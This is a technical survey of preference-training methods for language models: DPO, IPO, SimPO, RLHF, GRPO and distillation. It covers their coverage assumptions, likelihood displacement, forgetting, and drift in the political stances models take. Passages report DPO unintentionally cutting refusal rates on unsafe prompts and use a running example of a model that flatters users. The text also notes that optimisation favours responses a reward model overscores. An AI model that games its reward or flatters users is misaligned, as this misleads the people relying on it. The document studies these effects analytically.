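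Song and colleagues analyze how much this can reduce a policy's value, J. They assume that the responses in the pairs come from π_ref. Global coverage, as they define it, means that for some constant C, no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under π_ref. Let ε be the mean squared error of a DPO policy's implicit reward on responses from π_ref. With global coverage, J falls short of the best possible value by at most a multiple of C√ε. Without it, some policies with the same small error have a value of minus infinity.

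The proof again uses three responses, but now π_ref never produces y₃. Lowering the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ by √ε each keeps the error within the limit and multiplies their probabilities by e^(−√ε/β). The remaining probability goes to y₃, which makes the KL penalty infinite. If ε = 0.01, y₃ receives about 10 per cent of the probability at β = 1 and 63 per cent at β = 0.1.

RLHF needs less coverage as long as the reward model's scores stay within some bound R′. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from π_ref is then at most 2R′/β, so π_ref only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could make RLHF fail in the same way, but developers commonly clip or normalise rewards.

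These theorems compare what the methods require and don't show how much worse DPO will be in practice. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so C is finite. But with 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, the least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷, which makes C at least 10⁴⁷ and the guarantee useless. The corresponding constant for RLHF is never larger than C, but it can also be enormous.

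Song and colleagues credit Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, with showing that the policies RLHF can return are a subset of those DPO can return. If a reward function fits the labels as well as possible, the policy RLHF derives from it has an implicit reward that fits them equally well, so that policy also minimises the DPO loss. But DPO can also return policies that RLHF cannot. In the example by Xu and colleagues, π_ref never produces y₃, yet a policy with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9) over y₁, y₂ and y₃ minimises the DPO loss, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, returns (1, 0, 0). Song and colleagues object that this example needs annotators who never disagree and an implicit reward with arbitrarily large errors, and they give a construction that needs neither.

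The same paper also proposes a fix, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own samples. In the three-response example, HyPO with a very small penalty would pick the minimiser of the DPO loss closest to π_ref, about (0.50, 0.12, 0.38). On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a HyPO model with 2.8 billion parameters ended with a KL divergence of 49 from the reference policy, compared with 69 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred the HyPO model's summaries to the comparison summaries 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for DPO's.

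### Where each loss stops pushing

Offline losses also treat the compared responses differently. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one:

h = log( π(y_c)/π(y_r) ) − log( π_ref(y_c)/π_ref(y_r) )

The DPO loss is −log σ(βh). The magnitude of its gradient with respect to h is proportional to σ(−βh), which starts at one half and shrinks as h grows but never reaches zero. When annotators disagree about a pair, the gradients from opposing labels cancel once βh equals the log-odds of their preference. When all the labels agree, no gradient opposes the increase in h, so the loss always favors a larger h.

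Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) partly to prevent this. Its loss is ( h − 1/(2τ) )², where τ has the role of β. The push ends at h = 1/(2τ) and reverses beyond it. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − τh), which is flat once h reaches 1/τ. With β = τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the losses lead to these ratios between y₁ and y₂:

| Loss | π(y₁)/π(y₂) if annotators prefer y₁ 80% of the time | π(y₁)/π(y₂) if they always prefer y₁ |
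|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 | grows without limit |
| IPO | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| SLiC | 2.72 | any value from 2.72 up |

Developers tune β and τ separately for each method, so the shapes of the losses matter more here than the exact ratios. None of the three methods limits the probability of y₃, and Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can fail completely without global coverage.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, removes the reference policy from the loss. It compares the average log-probability per token, a(y) = log π(y)/|y|, where |y| is the response's length:

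L_SimPO = −log σ( β a(y_c) − β a(y_r) − γ )

Suppose a chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and a rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.5. The policy is more likely to produce the rejected response, since its total log-probability is −75 against −100, but SimPO ranks the chosen one higher because it compares the averages. The gradient shrinks as the weighted difference between the averages passes the margin γ, but like DPO's, it never reaches zero. Because the loss has no π_ref, only the starting point and the amount of training keep a SimPO policy near the reference model.

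Unanimous labels are the normal case, because most datasets contain one label per pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO on pairs that share no responses, using a policy with a separate parameter for each response. To minimise the loss, such a policy must reduce the probability of every rejected response to zero. The chosen responses need only some positive probability, so a policy can also minimise the loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses outside the data. Changing β alters how fast training approaches the minimum but does not rule out these policies.

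Training does not necessarily find such minimisers. If gradient descent starts from the reference policy and adjusts a separate score for each response, it moves all the probability to the chosen responses. The chosen responses can lose probability to responses outside the data only if the two share parameters, as all responses do in a language model.

### Pairs on which the reference policy disagrees with annotators

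The DPO loss measures each pair relative to the reference policy, so it can fall on a pair where the policy still favours the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine this case. Let δ(π) = log π(y_c) − log π(y_r), which is positive when the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. The formula for π* implies

δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β

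where Δr is the difference in reward, 1.386 if annotators prefer the chosen response 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that π_ref makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the chosen one, so that δ(π_ref) = −2.303. At β = 1 the optimal policy has δ = −0.916 and still makes the rejected response 2.5 times as likely. At β = 0.1 it has δ = 11.6 and almost always favours the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues call the set of policies with δ above δ(π_ref) but below zero the "undesirable solution space". These policies improve on the reference policy but still assign a higher probability to the response that annotators rejected. The paper's main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β for every pair.

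The "only if" is doubtful, because Calandriello and colleagues prove without that condition that the RLHF solution minimises the DPO loss under the Bradley-Terry model. In that model the labels depend on the difference in reward, and the DPO derivation holds whichever response π* favours. In the example at β = 1, DPO with noisy labels also settles at δ = −0.916. The condition therefore seems to identify when the optimal policy agrees with the annotators, not when RLHF and DPO agree with each other. The two methods do give different policies when all the labels on a pair agree, because DPO then keeps raising δ, while in RLHF a bounded reward model limits it. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also favour a rejected response, but regard this as the correct balance between reward and penalty.

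The DPO push weakens as the policy moves away from π_ref. In the example with β = 1 and unanimous labels, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 by the time δ reaches zero, so a short run may end with δ still below zero for many pairs. A developer who scores held-out pairs by implicit reward won't notice, because that test counts a pair as correct whenever δ(π) exceeds δ(π_ref). Yang and colleagues propose adding to the objective a constraint that steers δ itself above zero.

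### Likelihood displacement

A policy can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it "likelihood displacement" when chosen responses become less likely during preference training. In the warmth example, the probability of y₁ fell from 33 to 19 per cent even though annotators preferred it. Whether this does harm depends on which responses become more likely.

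To isolate the effect, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen and rejected responses were each one token long. The researchers repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
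|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", as well as a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", as well as variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as variants of "sure" |

The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. It represents the text so far as a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose token vectors were single numbers measuring agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is +1, a step towards agreement. This raises No relative to Never, as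 the loss requires, but it also raises Yes relative to both. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, but in the analysis by Razin and colleagues, too, the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors.

The effect can move a model away from the behaviour its developer is training for. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferred to compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label favoured one refusal over a similar one. Although no label favoured compliance over refusal, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell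 similarly on held-out prompts.

The researchers used the similarity of the two responses' hidden vectors to predict which pairs cause the most displacement. Across subsets of UltraFeedback, the ranking by this score matched how far the chosen responses' probability fell, whereas the number of edits separating the two texts did not predict it. Training on only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than this filtering did.

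Displacement can also be what a developer wants. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 shared features and drew preference pairs from only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. The shared features tracked the true reward in this simulation, whereas the direction that separated one refusal from another did not track the developer's aim.

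### Implicit and explicit reward models

Every DPO policy has an implicit reward, so researchers can compare it with an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds after training them from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The explicit model computes a response's reward from the hidden vector for the whole response, while the implicit model uses the response's probability. The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds for each.

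| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics in different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

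The first two rows are a clear case of underspecification. The two kinds of model were indistinguishable on held-out pairs, but on mathematics from another dataset, one kind was nearly perfect and the other was little better than guessing.

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by how one training step changes the rewards of other responses. When training raises the reward of "I agree", an explicit model also raises the reward of responses with similar hidden vectors, which often have similar meanings. In an implicit model, a response's reward can rise only if its probability rises relative to π_ref. A different word with the same meaning competes for probability at the same position, so its reward may fall. In a simplified setting with fixed hidden vectors and one-token responses, they prove that an implicit model never exceeds 50 per cent accuracy on tokens absent from the training data,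 even when it fits that data perfectly. An explicit model can rank such tokens correctly if the hidden vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

A controlled experiment with longer responses produced an even larger failure. Four chosen responses expressed agreement with a statement and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit models scored about 2 per cent, meaning they nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement.

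Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, which is often harder. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit ones, but could not produce a single valid route, so learning to recognise good responses evidently did not depend on learning to write them.

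Explicit reward models did not generalise better in every test. After training on general chat, the implicit models scored 10 points higher on mathematics and code, and the researchers did not establish why. The tests also covered only the ranking of finished responses. Still, the results are a reason to expect DPO to tie a preference to the wording in its training pairs. For example, a policy trained to favour candour expressed in a few stock phrases might not favour it in other wording.

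### Distilling from a set of reward models

Fisch and colleagues propose putting an explicit reward model back into offline training. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The developer first fits a reward model r̂ to the preference pairs, then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards matches the reward model's difference on any two responses:

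L = ( r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − β log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) + β log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) )²

Each pair now has a finite target, so training stops pushing the two responses' probabilities apart once it reaches that target, even if the annotators were unanimous. The pairs for this step need no human labels, so a developer can include responses that nobody compared. In the three-response example, adding a pair that includes y₃ would determine the policy completely. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently diverse pairs, distillation has the same solution as the KL-penalised objective for r̂.

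That solution depends on r̂'s estimate for y₃, which may be wrong. To allow for this, the method can use a set of plausible reward models and choose the policy whose improvement is largest in the worst case across the set. Improvement here is the gain in average reward over π_ref, minus the KL penalty. Suppose two reward models agree on y₁ and y₂ but give y₃ scores of 0 and 4.55. Raising y₃ above its reference probability reduces the improvement under the low score, and lowering it reduces the improvement under the high one. Because the reward models disagree this strongly, the best worst-case policy keeps y₃ at its reference probability of one third and divides the rest four to one between y₁ and y₂, giving (0.53, 0.13, 0.33).

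Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, particularly in its worst-case form. That form assumes that its set of reward models contains at least one reasonable approximation of the true preferences. Training several reward models on the same pairs doesn't ensure this. If honesty and agreeableness always vary together in those pairs and every reward model relies on agreeableness, their scores will agree, and the worst case over the set will not reveal the error.

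## Why training on the model's own samples favours nearby policies

An offline loss does not constrain the probabilities of responses that were not compared, so a policy can make those responses more likely without increasing the loss. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning it trains on responses sampled from the current policy. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that when many policies earn full reward, on-policy training tends to return one close in KL divergence to the starting policy, even if the objective has no KL penalty.

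### Reweighting what the model already produces

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a wrong answer y₁, a correct answer y₂ that opens by flattering the user, and a correct answer y₃ without flattery. The starting policy π₀ gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward depends only on correctness, so y₁ gets 0 and the other two get 1. Every policy that never produces y₁ gets full reward, however it divides its probability between y₂ and y₃.

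Now sample many responses from π₀, discard the wrong ones and train the model to imitate the rest. Three quarters of the correct samples are y₂, so the new policy is (0, 0.75, 0.25). Its divergence from the start is

0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

No other policy with full reward is as close:

| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Average reward | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.92 |
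| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.06 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.20 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.30 |

SFT on answers from a writer who never flatters would lead to the bottom row. SFT trains the policy to match its examples, and its loss doesn't favour examples the model was already likely to produce.

The result holds for any number of responses. Let S be the set of correct responses and π₀(·|S) the starting policy restricted to them. For any policy π that produces only correct responses,

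KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = KL( π ‖ π₀(·|S) ) − ln π₀(S)

The last term is the same for every such π, and the first is zero only when π equals π₀(·|S). Filtering the model's own samples therefore gives the nearest policy with full reward.

Policy gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, approximate this filtering. They weight the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by the response's reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, each update moves the policy towards imitating the correct samples. The updated policy then produces new samples, and the process repeats.

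### The theorem and its conditions

Shenfeld and colleagues state the result for a finite set of responses, a reward R that is always 0 or 1, and a convex family Π of policies that the model can represent. Let P* be the set of policies whose average reward is 1. Under "suitable regularity conditions", policy gradient converges to

π† = argmin over π in P* ∩ Π of KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Beyond what the headline suggests, the proof in the appendix requires Π to contain an optimal policy and to be an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Each round of imitation must also reach the best fit in the family, or miss it by errors that add up to a finite total over all rounds. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family, and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

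The condition on errors matters even with three responses. In practice, reinforcement learning takes a small step and samples again, long before it has finished imitating the last batch. If each response has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient in small steps, the ratio of y₂ to y₃ rises because the policy samples y₂ more often. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, the policy is about (0.01, 0.95, 0.04) and the ratio has risen from 3 to 24. Further training moves the policy slowly towards (0, 1, 0). Small steps therefore favour y₂, the likelier of the two at the start, more strongly than the theorem implies. The policy still ends much nearer to the starting model than one that imitates only y₃, but it isn't the nearest.

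### Forgetting as a test

A policy that stays near its starting point should also keep more of its earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by measuring forgetting, the fall in performance on tasks outside the new training data. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning they mostly used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

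The experiments compared the best trade-offs each method reached across dozens of models trained with different settings. As GRPO improved the language model on the new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and coding barely changed. With SFT, the model lost much more of its earlier performance for the same gain, most of all in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions also caused substantial forgetting in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

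To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built an experiment small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times. A three-layer network first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for any even digit, so many policies could score equally well. The divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task's images, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language-model runs, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

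The theorem uses this divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀). The difference is small in the digit experiment, where the theorem's version reached an R² of 0.93.

A further test separated the effect of distance from the effect of the algorithm. For the digit task, the researchers calculated the nearest fully correct labelling and trained a model on it with SFT. This model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. In this setting, the distribution the model learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

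On the chemistry questions, they also compared two on-policy methods with two offline ones. The on-policy methods were GRPO, which makes wrong responses less likely, and a simpler method that only imitates the model's own correct responses. Both stayed near the starting policy. The offline methods, SFT and SimPO, moved further for the same accuracy, although SimPO also makes wrong responses less likely. But SimPO's correct and incorrect responses came from other models, so the comparison doesn't show what an offline preference loss would do with pairs written by the starting policy.

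### Own samples or a KL penalty?

Many reinforcement learning recipes include an explicit KL penalty, which could explain their mild forgetting without any bias from sampling. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing GRPO with and without the penalty on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar either way, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient algorithm, reduced the gains on the target task but still kept forgetting well below SFT's.

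The SFT runs used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The loss in the table is the average drop in performance on tasks the model did not train on, including two safety tests, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
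| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

One of their results doesn't fit the theorem well. They also trained models by SFT on correct responses sampled from the starting model, the filtering step that should lead to the nearest optimal policy. After this training on general knowledge, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks and had a KL divergence of 39.3 from the start. With GRPO, it lost 0.3 points and had a divergence of 4.1. SFT probably did worse because the model saw at most five samples per prompt and learned those particular texts rather than the distribution they came from. GRPO's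 updates also vanish on a prompt once every sampled response is correct, whereas SFT keeps raising the probability of its examples. Generating fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but it had only six runs for each combination of model and task. Outside the digit experiment, KL divergence on the new task is at best a rough guide to forgetting.

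### On-policy training that loses the bias

Sampling from the current policy determines which texts the model trains on, but the loss determines how the update changes the model. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the model generates the text, and a second copy of the model, the teacher, provides the training target. The teacher receives the model's response along with extra material such as a worked solution, and training moves the model's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

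*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this target is generally further from π₀ than it needs to be. The comparison is with the policy that reweights π₀ just enough to reach the same success rate. The target's extra divergence from π₀ equals the divergence between the teacher's distribution and that reweighted policy, so it is zero only if the two coincide. In the example with flattery, a teacher that has read a plain solution might have the distribution (0, 0.2, 0.8), which favours y₃ over y₂ although both get the same reward. This policy gets full reward at a divergence of 1.58, when 0.92 would have been enough.

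The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher scored 56.4 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7 for GRPO and 32.7 for the original model. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4, and its tool-use score was 9.9 despite training on tool use, compared with 48.9 for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

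However, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and learning rate can strongly affect forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar trained small models to match larger teachers on text written by either the student or the teacher. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. We therefore can't tell from the SDPO runs how much of the forgetting came from the loss. The Piskorz experiments do support the theoretical point, because a teacher set the target in both conditions and training on the student's own samples didn't consistently reduce forgetting.

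### Learned rewards leave fewer ties

The theorem depends on ties, and a checker that returns 0 or 1 produces many of them, but a reward model trained on preferences gives almost every response a different score. If it gives y₂ a reward of 1 and y₃ a reward of 1.1, the only policy with the highest average reward is (0, 0, 1), the furthest in the first table. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting with a single best response, reward-weighted training on the model's own samples converges to that response.

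The starting policy still matters in two ways. Early updates favour y₂ because the policy samples it three times as often as y₃, so a short run may stop while y₂ is still ahead. Preference training also usually includes a KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the best policy in this example is about (0, 0.52, 0.48), a compromise between the reward model's slightly higher score for y₃ and the starting policy's much higher probability for y₂. This compromise depends on β and the length of training as well as on sampling.

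All the forgetting results for GRPO above come from tasks with checkable answers. How far they carry over to training with a reward model is uncertain, particularly because optimisation favours responses that the reward model scores too highly.

### Closeness on other prompts

A model can stay close to its starting policy on the training prompts and change a good deal on others. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that makes the distinction precise. Let B be the range of rewards on an earlier task, H the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token on that task's prompts. The change in average reward on the earlier task is then at most

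B · √( H·D / 2 )

For responses of up to 100 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.001 per token means that average reward on the earlier task can fall by up to 0.22. The divergence must be measured on the earlier task's prompts. Divergence on the new prompts can replace it only when the two sets are sufficiently alike. After training on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT.

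Averages can also hide larger losses. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on questions about medical images. With GRPO, the model reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on the new task, but its score on an object-counting test fell by 67 per cent. With a KL penalty on the training prompts, the score on the worst-affected benchmark still fell by 36 per cent. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens instead reduced the worst fall to 0.3 per cent. Text-only models forgot far less under reinforcement learning, so these figures probably overstate the losses in ordinary chat models.

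There is less evidence about values. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO for safety and then fine-tuned on school mathematics. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as they diverged further from the safety-trained model. This fits the idea that models are more likely to lose trained values as they move further from the model that learned them, but the scores do not show which stances changed.

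### Keeping the starting model's faults

In the example, the starting model flatters the user in three quarters of its correct answers. The nearest optimal policy flatters just as often, and training in small steps makes flattery even more common. A developer might well prefer the plain answer, which is equally correct, but a policy that always gives it is the furthest from the start in KL divergence, which measures how much a model has changed, whether for better or worse.

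Rare behaviour is also hard to learn from the model's own samples. If the starting policy gives a response a probability of 0.001, that response appears in only about 6 per cent of groups of 64 samples, and training cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled. SFT can supply such a response directly. Kumar and colleagues point out that no method that holds a model near a reference checks whether the reference model's behaviour was safe or desirable. The bias towards nearby policies may also help to explain why PPO has little effect on a model's stances in some experiments and why GRPO has difficulty undoing preferences that a model already has.

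Suppose the starting model advises telling the sister about the fiancé's debts 90% of the time, and both answers get the same reward. The nearest optimal policy still gives that advice 90% of the time. Its consistency would come from the starting model, since no annotator compared the two answers.

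## Experiments that change the training method or the order of stages

Changing the training algorithm or the order of the training stages can change a model's values even when the preference data stays the same. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained copies of the same models on the same pairs with PPO, DPO and SimPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also changed the order of the stages. In both studies, the resulting models' stances differed widely. Some of the differences probably arose because one method fitted the labels less closely than another, and those differences are not evidence of underspecification.

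### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from the PRISM conversations. They turned users' prompts into plain questions, grouped them by topic and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, the death penalty and climate action. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The tested model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The tested model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

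Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. A model that supported immigration with probability 0.30 before DPO and 0.83 after it would have a drift of +0.53.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train pretrained Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies on WildChat, which contains users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and others on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to teach values. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model was close to its most neutral point after 9 per cent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of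 a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15.

The models took on the slant of their training examples. In WildChat, 72 per cent of the conversations that touched on the test topics were neutral, and in a sample of these neutral conversations, 62 per cent were refusals rather than balanced answers. In Alpaca, 67 per cent of the relevant examples were supportive.

### The value gap in preference datasets

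The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They report "minimal to no" drift in this stage. That description is accurate for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 on UltraFeedback, but less accurate for climate action, where PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

They attribute this to a small value gap in these datasets. They estimated the stance of each chosen and each rejected response and measured the distance between the two. In most pairs the distance was close to zero, because the responses differed mainly in length, tone or style. Pairs like these don't determine how much weight a stance gets, however many a developer collects.

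To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with a wide gap between the two responses. They selected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had another language model write one supportive and one opposing response to each. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive response as chosen, and the other always marked the opposing one. The table shows how far the chosen stance moved, averaged over the 11 topics.

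| Starting model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B after WildChat | support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3 3B after WildChat | oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 3B after Alpaca | support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3 3B after Alpaca | oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

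Immigration is the paper's main example. When the labels favoured support, the Llama model trained on WildChat moved towards it by 0.00 with PPO, 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO. When they favoured opposition, it moved towards opposition by 0.08, 0.46 and 0.02. (The main text gives the 0.46 as a change in support, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 while support fell by 0.06.)

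Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO mostly preserves the stances from SFT, and that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't lean towards. The Qwen results fit this account of DPO, but the Llama results do not, because DPO moved Llama slightly further towards opposition than towards support, and on abortion it raised opposition by 0.90. The asymmetry is clearer with SimPO than with DPO.

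The findings on PPO depend on the starting model. When the Llama model had first been trained on Alpaca, PPO moved it further towards opposition than DPO did. These figures may belong to either Llama or Qwen, because the appendix prints exactly the same magnitudes for both, probably through a copying error.

The value gap explains DPO's results better than those of PPO or SimPO. DPO raised support for climate action by 0.01 on UltraFeedback and by 0.44 on the synthetic pairs, where the gap is wider. PPO raised it by 0.20 and 0.05, and SimPO by 0.27 and 0.24, apparently for the same Llama model. The wider gap therefore did not produce more drift with PPO or SimPO, although the UltraFeedback runs used six times as many pairs.

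### Neutral answers

The synthetic pairs only compare supporting responses with opposing ones, but the models trained on WildChat often answer neutrally. A neutral answer is therefore like y₃ in the earlier example with three responses. The labels can determine the ratio of support to opposition, but not how often the model should take a side.

The methods affected neutral answers very differently. On abortion, DPO cut the Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by about 0.85 whichever stance the labels favoured, while PPO left it almost unchanged. When the labels favoured opposition to climate action, DPO lowered the Qwen model's support by 0.37, but most of that probability went to neutral answers (+0.28) and little to opposition (+0.08). Similarly, when SimPO lowered the Llama model's support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.15, neutral answers rose by 0.16 and opposition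 did not increase. A policy that becomes neutral in this way may rank every pair as the labels do yet never express the stance the developer marked as preferred.

### What β and the learning rate could explain

DPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues took these values from earlier work that had tuned them for good general performance. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves the cause of DPO's larger drifts uncertain. They suggest that SimPO moves little because its gradient fades once a pair reaches the target margin. They found little change when they varied that margin, but they did not test a higher learning rate. The learning rate cannot explain all the differences between methods, since PPO moved further than DPO in the Alpaca runs despite its lower rate.

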